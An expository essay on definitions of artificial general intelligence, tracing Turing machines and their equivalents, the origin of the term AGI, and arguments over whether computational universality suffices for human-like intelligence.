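# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether Turing-equivalence is enough for human-like intelligence

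## Turing machines, their equivalents, and the phrase "artificial general intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad intelligence, where breadth is usually judged by comparison with people. Researchers disagree about the exact criterion, and companies that claim to have built AGI use several different ones.

One candidate definition comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols by following a finite table of rules. He proved that a single machine of this kind can imitate all the others. A system that can imitate any Turing machine is Turing-complete, or computationally universal. A system that computes exactly what Turing machines compute is Turing-equivalent. Almost every computer is Turing-equivalent if one ignores the limits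 of its memory. Since 1950 people have used this universality to argue that machines can think, and in 2025 it was used again to argue that brains and AI models are general.

A programmable pocket calculator is universal in the same sense, but few people would call it intelligent. Whether universality is enough for general intelligence therefore depends largely on what "universal" and "general" mean.

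### Three definitions of calculation

Turing machines came out of a problem in logic, the *Entscheidungsproblem* (decision problem), which asks for a general procedure that determines whether any given statement of first-order logic is provable. Proving that no such procedure exists requires an exact definition of a procedure. Alonzo Church at Princeton published a negative answer in April 1936. Turing (1936) reached the same result by a different method in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, which the London Mathematical Society received on 28 May. Church gave the machines their present name in his 1937 review of the paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*.

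Despite its name, a Turing machine is a model of a person writing at a desk, as Paulson notes in *On Turing machines* (2022). A paper tape, as long as the work requires, runs through a read/write head, and each square holds one symbol. The head also has an internal state, which serves as a small second memory. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, counts six basic operations: read the symbol under the head, write a symbol, move one square left, move one square right, change state, and halt. A program is a finite list of instructions that specify what to do for a given state and symbol.

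Take the sum 2 + 1, with numbers written as strokes, so that the tape reads `11+1`. The head starts in state p over the leftmost stroke. Three instructions are enough:

| State | Symbol under the head | Write | Then | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | blank | move right | q |
| q | 1 | 1 | move right | q |
| q | + | 1 | halt | – |

The machine erases one stroke, moves right to the plus sign and turns it into a stroke. That leaves `111`, which is 3. The same three lines add any two positive numbers, however long, because the machine stays in state q until it reaches the plus sign.

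Church's lambda calculus has no tape and no states, only functions. The expression λx.M stands for the function that takes x and returns M. The rule of calculation is substitution: to apply the function to something, put that thing wherever x occurs in M. Numbers have to be functions too. Church let the number n be the act of applying a function f to a starting point x, n times over, so that 1 is λf.λx.f x and 2 is λf.λx.f (f x). Addition is then λm.λn.λf.λx.m f (n f x), which applies f n times and then m times more. For 2 and 1, substitution gives:

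```
add 2 1
λf.λx. 2 f (1 f x)
λf.λx. 2 f (f x)
λf.λx. f (f (f x))
```

The last line applies f three times, so it is the number 3.

Emil Post, a logician in New York, worked out two systems. He devised the 1936 one independently of Turing, and it is nearly identical to Turing's machine. In it, a worker moves along a row of boxes and can mark a box, erase a mark, step left or right, and check whether the present box has a mark. To add 2 and 1, written as ■■□■, the worker erases the first mark, steps right to the next empty box, and marks it, leaving □■■■.

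Post's system of 1943 consists instead of rules for rewriting strings. Post proved that rules of one fixed form are enough. Each rule applies to strings that begin with a certain piece, removes that piece, and attaches another at the end. Two such rules can compute the sum `11+1`. The first removes a leading `1` and attaches a `1` at the end, and the second removes a leading `+` and attaches nothing. They turn `11+1` into `1+11`, then `+111`, then `111`, which the first rule leaves unchanged.

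### Why the three agree

The lambda calculus and Turing machines can compute the same functions, even though the lambda calculus works only with pure functions and a Turing machine works by moving a head along a tape. The proof shows that each system can simulate the other.

We can turn a Turing machine into rewriting rules by writing its whole situation as one string, with the letter for the state just left of the symbol under the head. The addition above then begins as `p11+1`. Each line of the table becomes a rule for replacing a few neighbouring symbols: `p1` becomes `_q` (with `_` for a blank), `q1` becomes `1q`, and `q+` becomes `h1`, where h marks the halt. The run is `p11+1`, `_q1+1`, `_1q+1`, `_1h11`. Rules of Post's rigid shape can't make these replacements in the middle of a string, but they can move the string round in a circle until the spot that needs changing reaches the front.

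A Turing machine can imitate Post's rules and the lambda calculus because their steps are simple operations on finite strings, which the machine can write on its tape. In the lambda calculus, for example, the machine performs a substitution by finding a function and its argument, copying the argument into each place where the variable stands, and renaming variables where two would clash.

Imitating a Turing machine in the lambda calculus takes more ingenuity, since the calculus has neither memory nor loops, and both have to be built out of functions. The pair of a and b is λs.s a b, a function that passes both items to its argument. Pairs inside pairs make a list, and two lists can hold the tape to the left and right of the head. A state is a function that selects a line of the table. Repetition comes from an expression called Y, λg.(λx.g (x x)) (λx.g (x x)). Y g equals g (Y g), so g always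 has another copy of the whole process to use. These parts are enough to write a function that carries out one step of the machine and then applies itself again until the machine halts. Turing sketched the equivalence with Church's calculus in an appendix, which he finished at Princeton on 28 August 1936, according to the chronology in KubeDojo's *The Universal Machine*.

To prove that a new system is Turing-complete, people only have to show that it can imitate one system that already qualifies, because one imitation can run inside another. They have done this for nearly every programming language, for Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die according to how many live neighbours they have) and for the card game Magic: The Gathering. Regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors, are not Turing-complete in their standard form because they have no memory that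 can grow. Strictly speaking, no physical computer is Turing-complete either. Copeland points out that a Turing machine can compute more than a Cray supercomputer, whose memory is finite. People ignore that limit in ordinary usage.

### The universal machine

The addition table does only one job. Turing went further and encoded such tables as strings of symbols. In his code, a state is a D followed by As, a tape symbol is a D followed by Cs (a bare D is a blank), and R stands for a move to the right. If p is DA, q is DAA and the stroke is DCC, the first line of the addition table becomes DADCCDRDAA, which means "in state p, on reading a stroke, write a blank, move right and enter state q".

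The universal machine starts with a description of this kind on its own tape, where it also keeps a record of the imitated machine's current state and tape. It repeatedly finds the current state and symbol in the record, searches the description for the line that begins with that pair, and changes the record as the rest of the line directs. Its own table never changes. Because the machine only has to find, compare and copy symbols, a small table can handle descriptions of any size. Copeland cites a universal machine by Marvin Minsky with 4 symbols and 28 instructions, and Yurii Rogozhin later built one with 22 instructions. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces the passage in which Turing described "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence".

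Program and data now share one memory, so we can change what the machine does by changing symbols, without rewiring it. Copeland considers this Turing's greatest contribution to the development of the digital computer.

The same trick shows that some well-defined problems are beyond every Turing machine, including universal ones. One is determining, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose some machine H could do this. Then one could build a machine that takes a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts on its own text. The new machine loops forever if the program halts, and halts if it does not. Given its own text, this machine halts exactly if it doesn't, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Turing machines also cannot print the digits of most real numbers. There are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, and Georg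 Cantor had shown that there are more reals than that, so most reals have no program that prints them.

### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

The Church–Turing thesis differs from the mathematical results so far because it ties the mathematics to something people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* formulates it as the claim that a Turing machine can compute every mathematical function whose values can be worked out by an effective method. In the entry, "effective" and its synonym "mechanical" are technical terms. Copeland defines an effective method as a finite set of instructions that a human being could carry out with only pencil and paper, and without insight or ingenuity. The converse is easy to show, because a person can work through any Turing machine's table by hand.

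Nobody can prove the thesis like a theorem, because "effective method" is an informal notion, but the evidence for it is good. Turing contended that his machine's operations "include all those which are used in the computation of a number", and he supported this by analysing how a person computes at a desk. Such a person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, takes in only a few at a glance, and passes through finitely many relevant states of mind, so any complicated step breaks down into steps that a Turing machine can take. The three formalisms provide further evidence because they define the same functions despite having little in common on the surface.

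People sometimes mistakenly stretch the Church-Turing thesis into the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine could. Copeland argues that neither Turing nor Church stated this, and he describes imaginary machines that would violate it. In one of them, an ordinary addition program runs on a tape that already holds the infinitely many digits of two uncomputable numbers, and writes out their sum, which no Turing machine with a finite input could produce. The example is logically sound, but it is a weak reason to expect such a machine, because the uncomputability comes from the input and nobody knows where to get an input like that. Copeland also remarks that nothing known rules out a brain of this kind, which is probably best read as a statement about how little the thesis excludes.

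Quantum computers are a less exotic case. A person with a pencil cannot perform all of their basic operations, so their algorithms are not effective methods, but Turing machines can compute every function that quantum computers can.

People also stretch the thesis to cover thought. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, presents it as the assertion that human thought cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot. This is a far bigger claim than the thesis itself, which concerns a clerk who follows rules. The definition of "effective" deliberately excludes insight. Whether insight is itself rule-following at some lower level is an open question, and citing Church and Turing cannot settle it. The thesis also doesn't imply that a universal machine would think if it had the right program. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed something closer to that in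 1976, as an empirical hypothesis. Nor does the thesis cover the effort of finding a program or the time it takes to run.

### Three meanings of "general", and two of "human"

A machine can be general in the sense that it can run any program. This property is called universality, and a new laptop has it before anyone installs anything. All universal machines are equally universal, even though a supercomputer is faster than a laptop.

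"General" can also describe a system that can succeed in any environment, handling unfamiliar problems with the program it already has. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss (2002) gives a version of this idea, in which general intelligence is the ability to learn anything, in principle. Its mark is the capacity to acquire knowledge and skills, however few the system has at the start. Voss concedes that generality can weaken performance on a particular task. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language and direct air traffic. Success in literally every environment is out of reach. In the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel explained that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a truly general agent, would need infinite computing power.

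The most common meaning today is the ability to do the range of things people do. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg sets the minimum for AGI at an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. This is a more modest standard than success at everything, since people are bad at many things. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, grants that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

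These meanings are easy to confuse, but a machine can fit one without fitting another. The programmable calculator can run any program but does almost nothing unaided. An unimaginably large but finite table, with a suitable response for every situation a person could meet in a lifetime, would cover the human range without being able to run arbitrary programs. Nobody could build such a table, so it shows only that the link between universality and human abilities is not a logical one. Anyone who argues that a machine is generally intelligent because it can run any program still has to explain where the right program comes from.

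"Human" needs a similar distinction. A human-level system performs as well as people, while a human-like system works or learns the way people do. Deep Blue was beyond human level at chess, but it searched millions of positions per second, which is nothing like how a grandmaster thinks. A program could also reproduce the way a child learns words, including the mistakes, and perform worse than any adult. Generality is separate from both. Voss's own project aimed at roughly animal-level cognition, and his essay places a dog's flexibility between hard-wired responses and human learning.

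Turing-equivalence concerns which functions a system can compute, not how it computes them. Turing's head, Church's substitutions and Post's rotating string all arrive at 3 by very different processes. Such differences may not matter for human-level performance, but whether a system is "human-like" in the strict sense depends entirely on how it computes.

### Where the phrase "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and artificial general intelligence could set off an unstable arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that would match or beat the brain "in complexity and speed", could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could do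 almost any industrial or military job that now needs a human mind. Such AI might be modelled on the brain, but the definition requires neither that nor consciousness, so in the terms above it describes intelligence that is human-level but not necessarily human-like.

The paper had no influence on the people who made the phrase popular. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title *Real AI*. Goertzel found the title too provocative, because narrow AI is real too, and emailed friends to ask for a better one. Legg, who had worked for Goertzel's company Webmind in the late 1990s, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

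First-hand accounts of the date differ slightly. Goertzel gave it as "2002 or so" in a blog post of 28 August 2011, as around 2002 in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, and as 2001 or 2002 on the AI Podcast. The best evidence for the date is Voss's essay, dated 22 August 2002, which uses both the phrase and the abbreviation. It also announces a forthcoming book called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, so the new phrase was in use that August while the book still had its old title.

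Legg has the best claim to having proposed the phrase. He remembers suggesting it, and Goertzel named him in the blog post and the interview, though on the podcast Goertzel was unsure whether it had been Legg or Voss. Voss told Intel in an interview that the three of them decided on the title together, which is compatible with Legg having suggested it. Goertzel also gives 2005 as the book's year of publication, but its catalogue date is 2007.

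Goertzel learned only later that Gubrud had used the phrase before him. According to the blog post, the two first met at the second AGI conference, in 2010, but according to the interview they met at AGI-09. The 2009 date is probably right, since the first full conference was in Memphis in 2008 and the series has been annual since.

These researchers wanted a separate term because "AI" had come to cover programs that did one thing. Legg wanted a name for the old goal of a machine that could learn, reason, use language, write poetry and do mathematics, at a time when typical systems only played poker or turned text into speech. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that after Deep Blue, some researchers felt their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original goal. The researchers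 also had a social motive. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the first AGI workshop, in Bethesda in 2006, brought out many researchers who had kept such ambitions quiet to protect their reputations.

Goertzel objected to using the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who built systems like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence", on the other hand, recalled the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

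In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the name for a body of research "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". Legg also had a field of study in mind. Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of machine, which needs a definition in a way that a field does not. Legg told Google DeepMind that not defining the term at the start was perhaps a mistake.

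## The view that a universal computer has all that intelligence needs

A universal machine can run every program, including a program for general intelligence if there is one. On this view the hardware for AGI, apart from speed and memory, has existed since about 1950, and only the software is missing.

People have drawn conclusions of very different strength from the universality of computers. The modest conclusion is that some program would make a universal machine intelligent. A stronger one is that every large enough machine of the right class already has the means of intelligence and only needs to be organised. One could even hold that a machine is generally intelligent simply because it is universal. The arguments for the modest conclusion are good, but they don't support the last one.

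### Turing's argument from imitation

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether a digital computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game. He admitted only digital computers to the test, and used their universality to argue that this restriction excludes almost no machines.

The argument begins with discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of its three positions. A small table describes the machine completely:

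| Position now | Next position, lever free | Next position, lever held | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 | off |
| q2 | q3 | q2 | off |
| q3 | q1 | q3 | on |

Anyone with this table can work out what the lamp will do for any sequence of lever positions. A digital computer can do the same calculation and print "on" or "off" at the right moments. Given the table of any discrete-state machine, however large the table, a computer with enough storage and speed can give the same answers as that machine. So if any discrete-state machine can play the imitation game well, a digital computer with the right program can play it equally well. Turing could then restate the question as whether one computer, C, could play satisfactorily with adequate storage, more speed and an appropriate program.

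Turing admitted that the brain is not a discrete-state machine. A small error in measuring a nerve impulse may make a large difference to what happens next, so a computer might fail to predict what a particular brain will do. Turing replied that the computer only has to give the right sort of answer. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact results. If asked for the value of π, a computer could imitate the analyser by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14 and smaller probabilities for the rest. An interrogator would find it very hard to tell the computer from the analyser.

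That works for π, but extending it to brains assumes that whatever the computer fails to reproduce is noise that doesn't affect intelligence. The assumption is plausible, since people still make sense when they are tired or slightly feverish, but it is about brains and doesn't follow from the mathematics of universal machines.

Turing also estimated how much storage a computer would need to play the imitation game. He measured storage in binary digits, taking the base-two logarithm of the number of states. The three-state wheel has a capacity of about 1.6, and the Manchester computer of his day had about 165,000. Estimates for the brain ran from 10^10 to 10^15. Turing preferred the low end and thought most of the capacity was used for visual memories. He would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 binary digits, or about 125 megabytes. He was less worried about speed, because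 the parts of a computer already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish, if none of their work had to be discarded. (That comes to about 1.1 billion digits if they work every day of the year.) He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a much simpler program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He therefore expected much of the right program to come from learning.

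Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming", but admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" that anyone would solve it. Universality implies that a digital computer can be intelligent if any machine in a very wide class can, but it leaves open whether any such intelligent machine exists.

### Brains as physical systems

The brain is the obvious candidate for an intelligent machine, if a computer can imitate it. In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing listed the idea that a computer can do this among the assumptions that people could reasonably challenge. It required the brain's behaviour to be predictable by calculation, at least in principle. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such a prediction impossible even in theory.

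The physicist David Deutsch has tried to derive this assumption from physics. In a 1985 paper that helped to found quantum computing, he proposed that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Such a computer can reproduce the probabilities of quantum events, which avoids Eddington's difficulty. Ordinary computers can compute the same functions, though perhaps far more slowly. A brain is a finite physical system, so some program reproduces whatever it does, and Deutsch concluded in *Creative Blocks* (2012) that AGI must be possible.

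This is probably the best argument for the modest conclusion. Its premise is much stronger than the Church–Turing thesis, which is only about what a person can calculate by following rules. Known physics supports the premise well, but someone who expects new physics in the brain can reject it without making a logical mistake.

Deutsch claims only that AGI is possible. In Deutsch's view, a person is a program that can create new explanations, and nobody yet knows how to write such a program. Making computers faster or giving them more memory does not bring them closer to being people, because we lack a theory of how creativity works. Someone might get the program without the theory by copying a brain in enough detail, but they would not be able to explain why the resulting mind works.

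A perfect imitation of a brain might have a mind, or it might only behave as if it did. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2011, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that it would have a mind. His thesis of computational sufficiency holds that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having one.

Chalmers gives "structure" an exact meaning by describing a computation as a set of parts, each with its own state, and rules that determine each part's next state from the input and the current states of the parts. A physical system implements the computation if it has corresponding parts that actually cause one another to change in that pattern. Chalmers argues that mental properties depend on this causal pattern and not on the material. Suppose surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with chips that affect their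 neighbours in exactly the same way. Each replacement would preserve both the causal pattern and the person's behaviour, and Chalmers finds it implausible that the mind would fade or suddenly vanish along the way.

Many people will not share that intuition, and it has little to do with universality as such. Chalmers's thesis is about how a system produces its answers, which Turing-equivalence leaves open. A giant table of ready-made replies would lack the right structure, however good its replies were. For Chalmers, universality matters because a universal machine can take on the right structure by running the right program, but the thesis gives no reason to credit the machine with a mind until it does so.

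### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had been writing AI programs and studying human problem-solving together since the 1950s, made a bolder claim about people and all machines of a class they called physical symbol systems. They presented it in their Turing Award lecture in October 1975 and published it the next year. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* defines a physical symbol system as having physical patterns called symbols, which combine into larger structures called expressions, and processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions.

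Designation and interpretation separate such a system from a machine that only rearranges marks. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. For example, a household robot's stored expression (kitchen-door open) designates the door if the robot can use it to find the door and shut it, or if the robot plans a different route when the door is closed. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process, as when the robot reads (shut kitchen-door) and shuts the door.

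Newell and Simon add some conditions of completeness, including that any symbol may designate any expression, that every process of the machine has an expression that designates it, and that the machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions. They point out that the resulting description closely fits any general-purpose computer, and fits one running Lisp, the programming language in which most AI researchers then worked, even more closely.

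Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system that is large enough "can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence". A laptop with only Lisp installed is a physical symbol system, or close to one, but it isn't intelligent. The hypothesis is that someone could make it intelligent by organizing it further, without adding a different kind of machinery.

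Newell and Simon use "general intelligent action" to mean the scope of intelligence seen in people, who can behave appropriately in any real situation "within some limits of speed and complexity". A program that took a thousand years to answer a simple question would therefore not count.

Newell and Simon described the further organising in a second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. A problem supplies a test for solutions, and the system needs a generator that produces candidates. To solve ax + b = cx + d, a system could try one expression after another in place of x and check whether the two sides agree, but it could reach (d − b)/(a − c) in a few steps by collecting the terms in x. In chess, the test for checkmate is simple, but nobody had a generator that produced only winning moves, so programs and people had to consider alternatives and judge them by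 rough measures. Augusto (2021), in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, interprets this as an account of intelligence itself, as the ability to generate only structures that look promising. If that is right, nearly all the work of building an intelligent machine remains after one has a universal machine.

Newell and Simon supported the sufficiency half of the main hypothesis with evidence from AI programs, and the necessity half with evidence from psychology. For the first chess programs, playing legal moves with some sign of purpose was an achievement. They soon reached the level of human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years they were competing with serious amateurs. In the psychological work, researchers asked people to think aloud while they solved problems, then wrote programs that went through similar steps. These think-aloud records were the source of many basic mechanisms of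 the General Problem Solver, an early program that separated problem-solving methods from knowledge of particular tasks. Unusually for an argument involving universality, this evidence concerns human-like processes as well as human-level results.

This evidence was suggestive at best. Success in chess and puzzles is much narrower than success in any real situation, and people who think aloud about a logic problem may be reporting the part of thought that most resembles symbol manipulation. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of rival theories in their favour, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown how its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. That argument lost most of its force once neural networks became serious competitors.

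Newell made the connection with universality explicit in *Physical symbol systems* (1980). He defined a small example system, with a memory, a control, an input, an output and operators such as "assign" and "copy", and showed that it is equivalent to a universal machine. This equivalence depends on the two basic notions of 1976, designation and interpretation. To imitate another machine, a system needs an expression that designates that machine, and it must interpret the expression by doing what the other machine would do. Turing's universal machine does the same when it reads a description from its tape and follows it.

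### Whether universality is itself intelligence

Nobody in this group holds that a machine is generally intelligent just because it is universal. Turing's wording in *Can Digital Computers Think?* comes closest. He asserted that if the word "brain" fits any machine, it fits every digital computer. His reason was that a digital computer with enough storage and speed, if "suitably programmed", could imitate any such machine and would then be a brain too.

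Turing illustrated the difference with two men who want to write their autobiographies, one of whom has had a much more eventful life. Both can write, but the man with the eventful life needs more paper and has to think harder about what to put down. Similarly, imitating a more complicated brain takes a larger store and a more complicated program, but not a more complicated kind of computer. Turing compared programming a computer to behave like a brain to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper or any knowledge of what to write. He fully agreed with critics who objected to the phrase "electronic brain" because nobody yet knew how to write the program. In his 1950 paper, he had likewise asked only whether there are imaginable computers that would do well in the imitation game, not whether all digital computers would.

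Newell also treated universality as only one requirement for a mind. Augusto reproduces his list of thirteen constraints on any mind. The first is universality, the ability to behave as an almost arbitrary function of the environment. The other twelve include acting in real time, using vast amounts of knowledge, coping with error and the unexpected, using language, and learning. A bare universal machine meets very few of these twelve. In a passage that Port excerpts for students in *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, Newell wrote that researchers were looking for "the further specifications of physical symbol systems that constitute the human mind", a search that would be pointless if universality were enough.

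Other writers sometimes treat the two ideas as the same. Augusto says that a symbol system is capable of general intelligence and offers "general-purpose system" as a more technical way to say this, but then lists what such a system needs to be truly general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called brains and AI models approximate Turing machines in 2025, but he was talking about what such systems could learn in theory.

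Defining "general intelligence" as the ability to run any program would include programmable calculators, so people would need another term for what those calculators lack. Equating universality with intelligence is best treated as a confusion between two senses of "general", or as a view that critics attribute to people who hold a weaker one.

### Does the hypothesis go beyond universality?

A more serious worry is that the physical symbol system hypothesis collapses into the modest conclusion. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau raised it after a dispute about ALVINN, a neural network that Pomerleau had trained to steer a vehicle from camera images of the road. ALVINN seemed to work without symbols, but Alonso Vera and Simon argued in 1993 that it was a symbol system. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems* (1994), Touretzky and Pomerleau answered that Vera and Simon had "burst the seams"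 of the hypothesis by stretching it to cover ALVINN.

Touretzky and Pomerleau object that if any signal counts as a symbol, the physical symbol system hypothesis becomes too easy to satisfy. Every digital computer is then a physical symbol system, and given enough memory it is also universal. A universal machine can simulate anything that can be digitised accurately enough, including an intelligent animal. Physical symbol systems are therefore sufficient for intelligence, they write, "unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic". It is nearly as easy to show that physical symbol systems are necessary for intelligence, because every brain carries signals. Twenty years of chess programs and think-aloud experiments would have been unnecessary, since Turing's 1950 argument, with some physics added, already gives the result.

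A year earlier, Touretzky (1993) had explained in *The Hearts of Symbols* why cognitive scientists should care about the difference. The Church–Turing thesis makes all schemes of symbols equivalent in what they can compute, but Touretzky calls this equivalence "irrelevant to cognitive science", because it ignores whether neurons could implement a scheme, what mental resources it would use, and whether it would run in real time. The equivalence also leaves out what people do with symbols. For example, people use analogy to extend the word "heart" from the organ to artichoke hearts and the heart of an argument. Marks on a Turing machine's tape can be copied and combined, but for Touretzky the crucial operations on the symbols in people's heads are analogy, association and reference, and nobody had a satisfactory theory of how those work.

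The best reply on behalf of the hypothesis is that Newell and Simon meant something stricter by "symbol". They knew the general argument that a universal machine can carry out any computation someone can specify, and they wrote that their hypothesis "goes far beyond" it. They claimed that an intelligent system has a particular architecture, which contains expressions that designate things and works by building and interpreting them. They noted that nothing in Turing's, Post's or Church's formalisms looks, on the surface, like a symbol that designates. They also called the hypothesis "an empirical generalization and not a theorem" and allowed that it could be false.

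Newell's 1980 proof is compatible with this, because it shows only that symbol systems and universal machines can compute the same functions, not that every process inside a universal machine is symbol manipulation in the strict sense. A computer running a network like ALVINN uses symbols to execute the program, but the network itself may contain nothing that both designates a road or a kerb and can combine with other symbols.

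The reply defends the claim of necessity better than the claim of sufficiency. If brains are computable, some program reproduces human intelligence, and any symbol system with enough memory can run it, because symbol systems are universal. That already meets most of the requirement that a system "can be organized further". The remaining empirical content concerns the limits on speed, and perhaps the expectation that the organising will consist of designating symbols and heuristic search. Repeated failures of symbolic programs would count against that expectation without refuting sufficiency as Newell and Simon defined it, since a better organisation might always be found.

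The claim that symbols are necessary for general intelligence is much more open to refutation, because a neural network that achieved general intelligence without designating, combinable symbols would disprove it. Defenders could follow Vera and Simon and count whatever the network contains as symbols, but that would return them to the version of the hypothesis that Touretzky and Pomerleau found trivial.

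## The view that universality leaves out organisation, time and memory

Most critics of arguments from universality accept that some program might make a universal machine intelligent. They object that universality explains very little, because the many systems that have it differ greatly in their organisation and in the time and memory they need.

### How cheap universality is

Rule 110 is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all change at once. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states the whole rule in a sentence: a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right holds a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both of its neighbours hold a 1. Starting from a single 1, drawn here as `#`, the first seven rows are:

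```
.......#
......##
.....###
....##.#
...#####
..##...#
.###..##
```

Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine. Cook's method translates the machine in stages into a starting row of cells, with a pattern in the middle and repeating patterns on both sides. As the rule produces new rows, small groups of cells travel through a regular background, and their collisions do the computing.

One of the intermediate stages is a tag system, a kind of string-rewriting system that goes back to Emil Post. At each step, a tag system removes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a string and adds a new piece at the end, which depends only on the first symbol removed. Cook mentions a tiny one by Liesbeth De Mol, which removes two symbols at a time and has three rules: A adds CY, C adds A, and Y adds AAA. Starting from three As, it produces `AAA`, `ACY`, `YCY`, `YAAA`, `AAAAA`. This turns 3 into 5.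 In general, the system halves even numbers and turns an odd number x into (3x + 1)/2. Tag systems with longer lists of rules can simulate any Turing machine, by a method that John Cocke and Marvin Minsky published in 1964.

The card game Magic: The Gathering is Turing-complete, although its designers only meant to make a game about duelling wizards. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, built a universal machine with 2 states and 18 symbols inside a two-player game, using tournament-legal cards. The tape consists of creature tokens. Each token's creature type stands for a symbol, and its strength shows how far it is from the head. The token under the head has strength 2, its neighbours have strength 3, and so on. Tokens to the left of the head are green, and those to the right are white.

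The instructions are 36 creatures, one for each combination of state and symbol, that react when another creature dies. Other cards alter the text on these creatures so that one, for example, creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. To read the tape, a player casts a spell that weakens every creature by 2, which kills only the token under the head. If that token was an Aetherborn (symbol 1), a white Sliver (symbol 18) replaces it, and the colour white means the head moves left. Further spells strengthen the tokens on one side and weaken those on the other, which shifts the head by one place. The rules force every move, and one step of the machine takes three or four of that player's turns.

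Dalaklis and Fields (2026), in *Riftbound is Turing Complete*, fitted a whole computation into a single turn of another card game, assuming the opponent doesn't interfere. To their knowledge, Magic was the only trading card game previously known to be Turing-complete.

### The Turing tarpit

Alan Perlis, a pioneer of programming languages, warned programmers in 1982 about the "Turing tar-pit", where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy". Rule 110 is a good example, because the 1964 method made tag systems, and therefore Rule 110, exponentially slower than the machines they imitate. A tag system processes its string without recording which symbols are next to each other, so it has to write numbers as rows of strokes. Writing a million then takes a million symbols instead of twenty binary digits.

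In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a more efficient translation, whose running time grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the length of the computation. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) relies on the same fact about Rule 110. Polynomial growth can still be slow in practice. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), some very small machines that imitate Rule 110 need on the order of t⁴(log t)² steps to do what an ordinary Turing machine does in t. For a thousand steps, that is about a hundred trillion, ignoring constant factors, which would take a computer performing a billion steps per second more than a day.

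Cognitive scientists use the phrase "Turing tarpit" for a mistake in explanation. Derthick and Plaut (1986), in *Is Distributed Connectionism Compatible with the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis?*, take it from Newell's 1980 paper and apply it to the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence. Symbol systems are universal, so they are sufficient for any behaviour that a machine can produce. Accepting the claim for that reason is a mistake because it treats all universal systems as equivalent, which hides the differences in structure that a theory of intelligence is supposed to explain. Derthick and Plaut therefore propose that organising a symbol system to make it intelligent must not consist of simulating a non-symbolic system.

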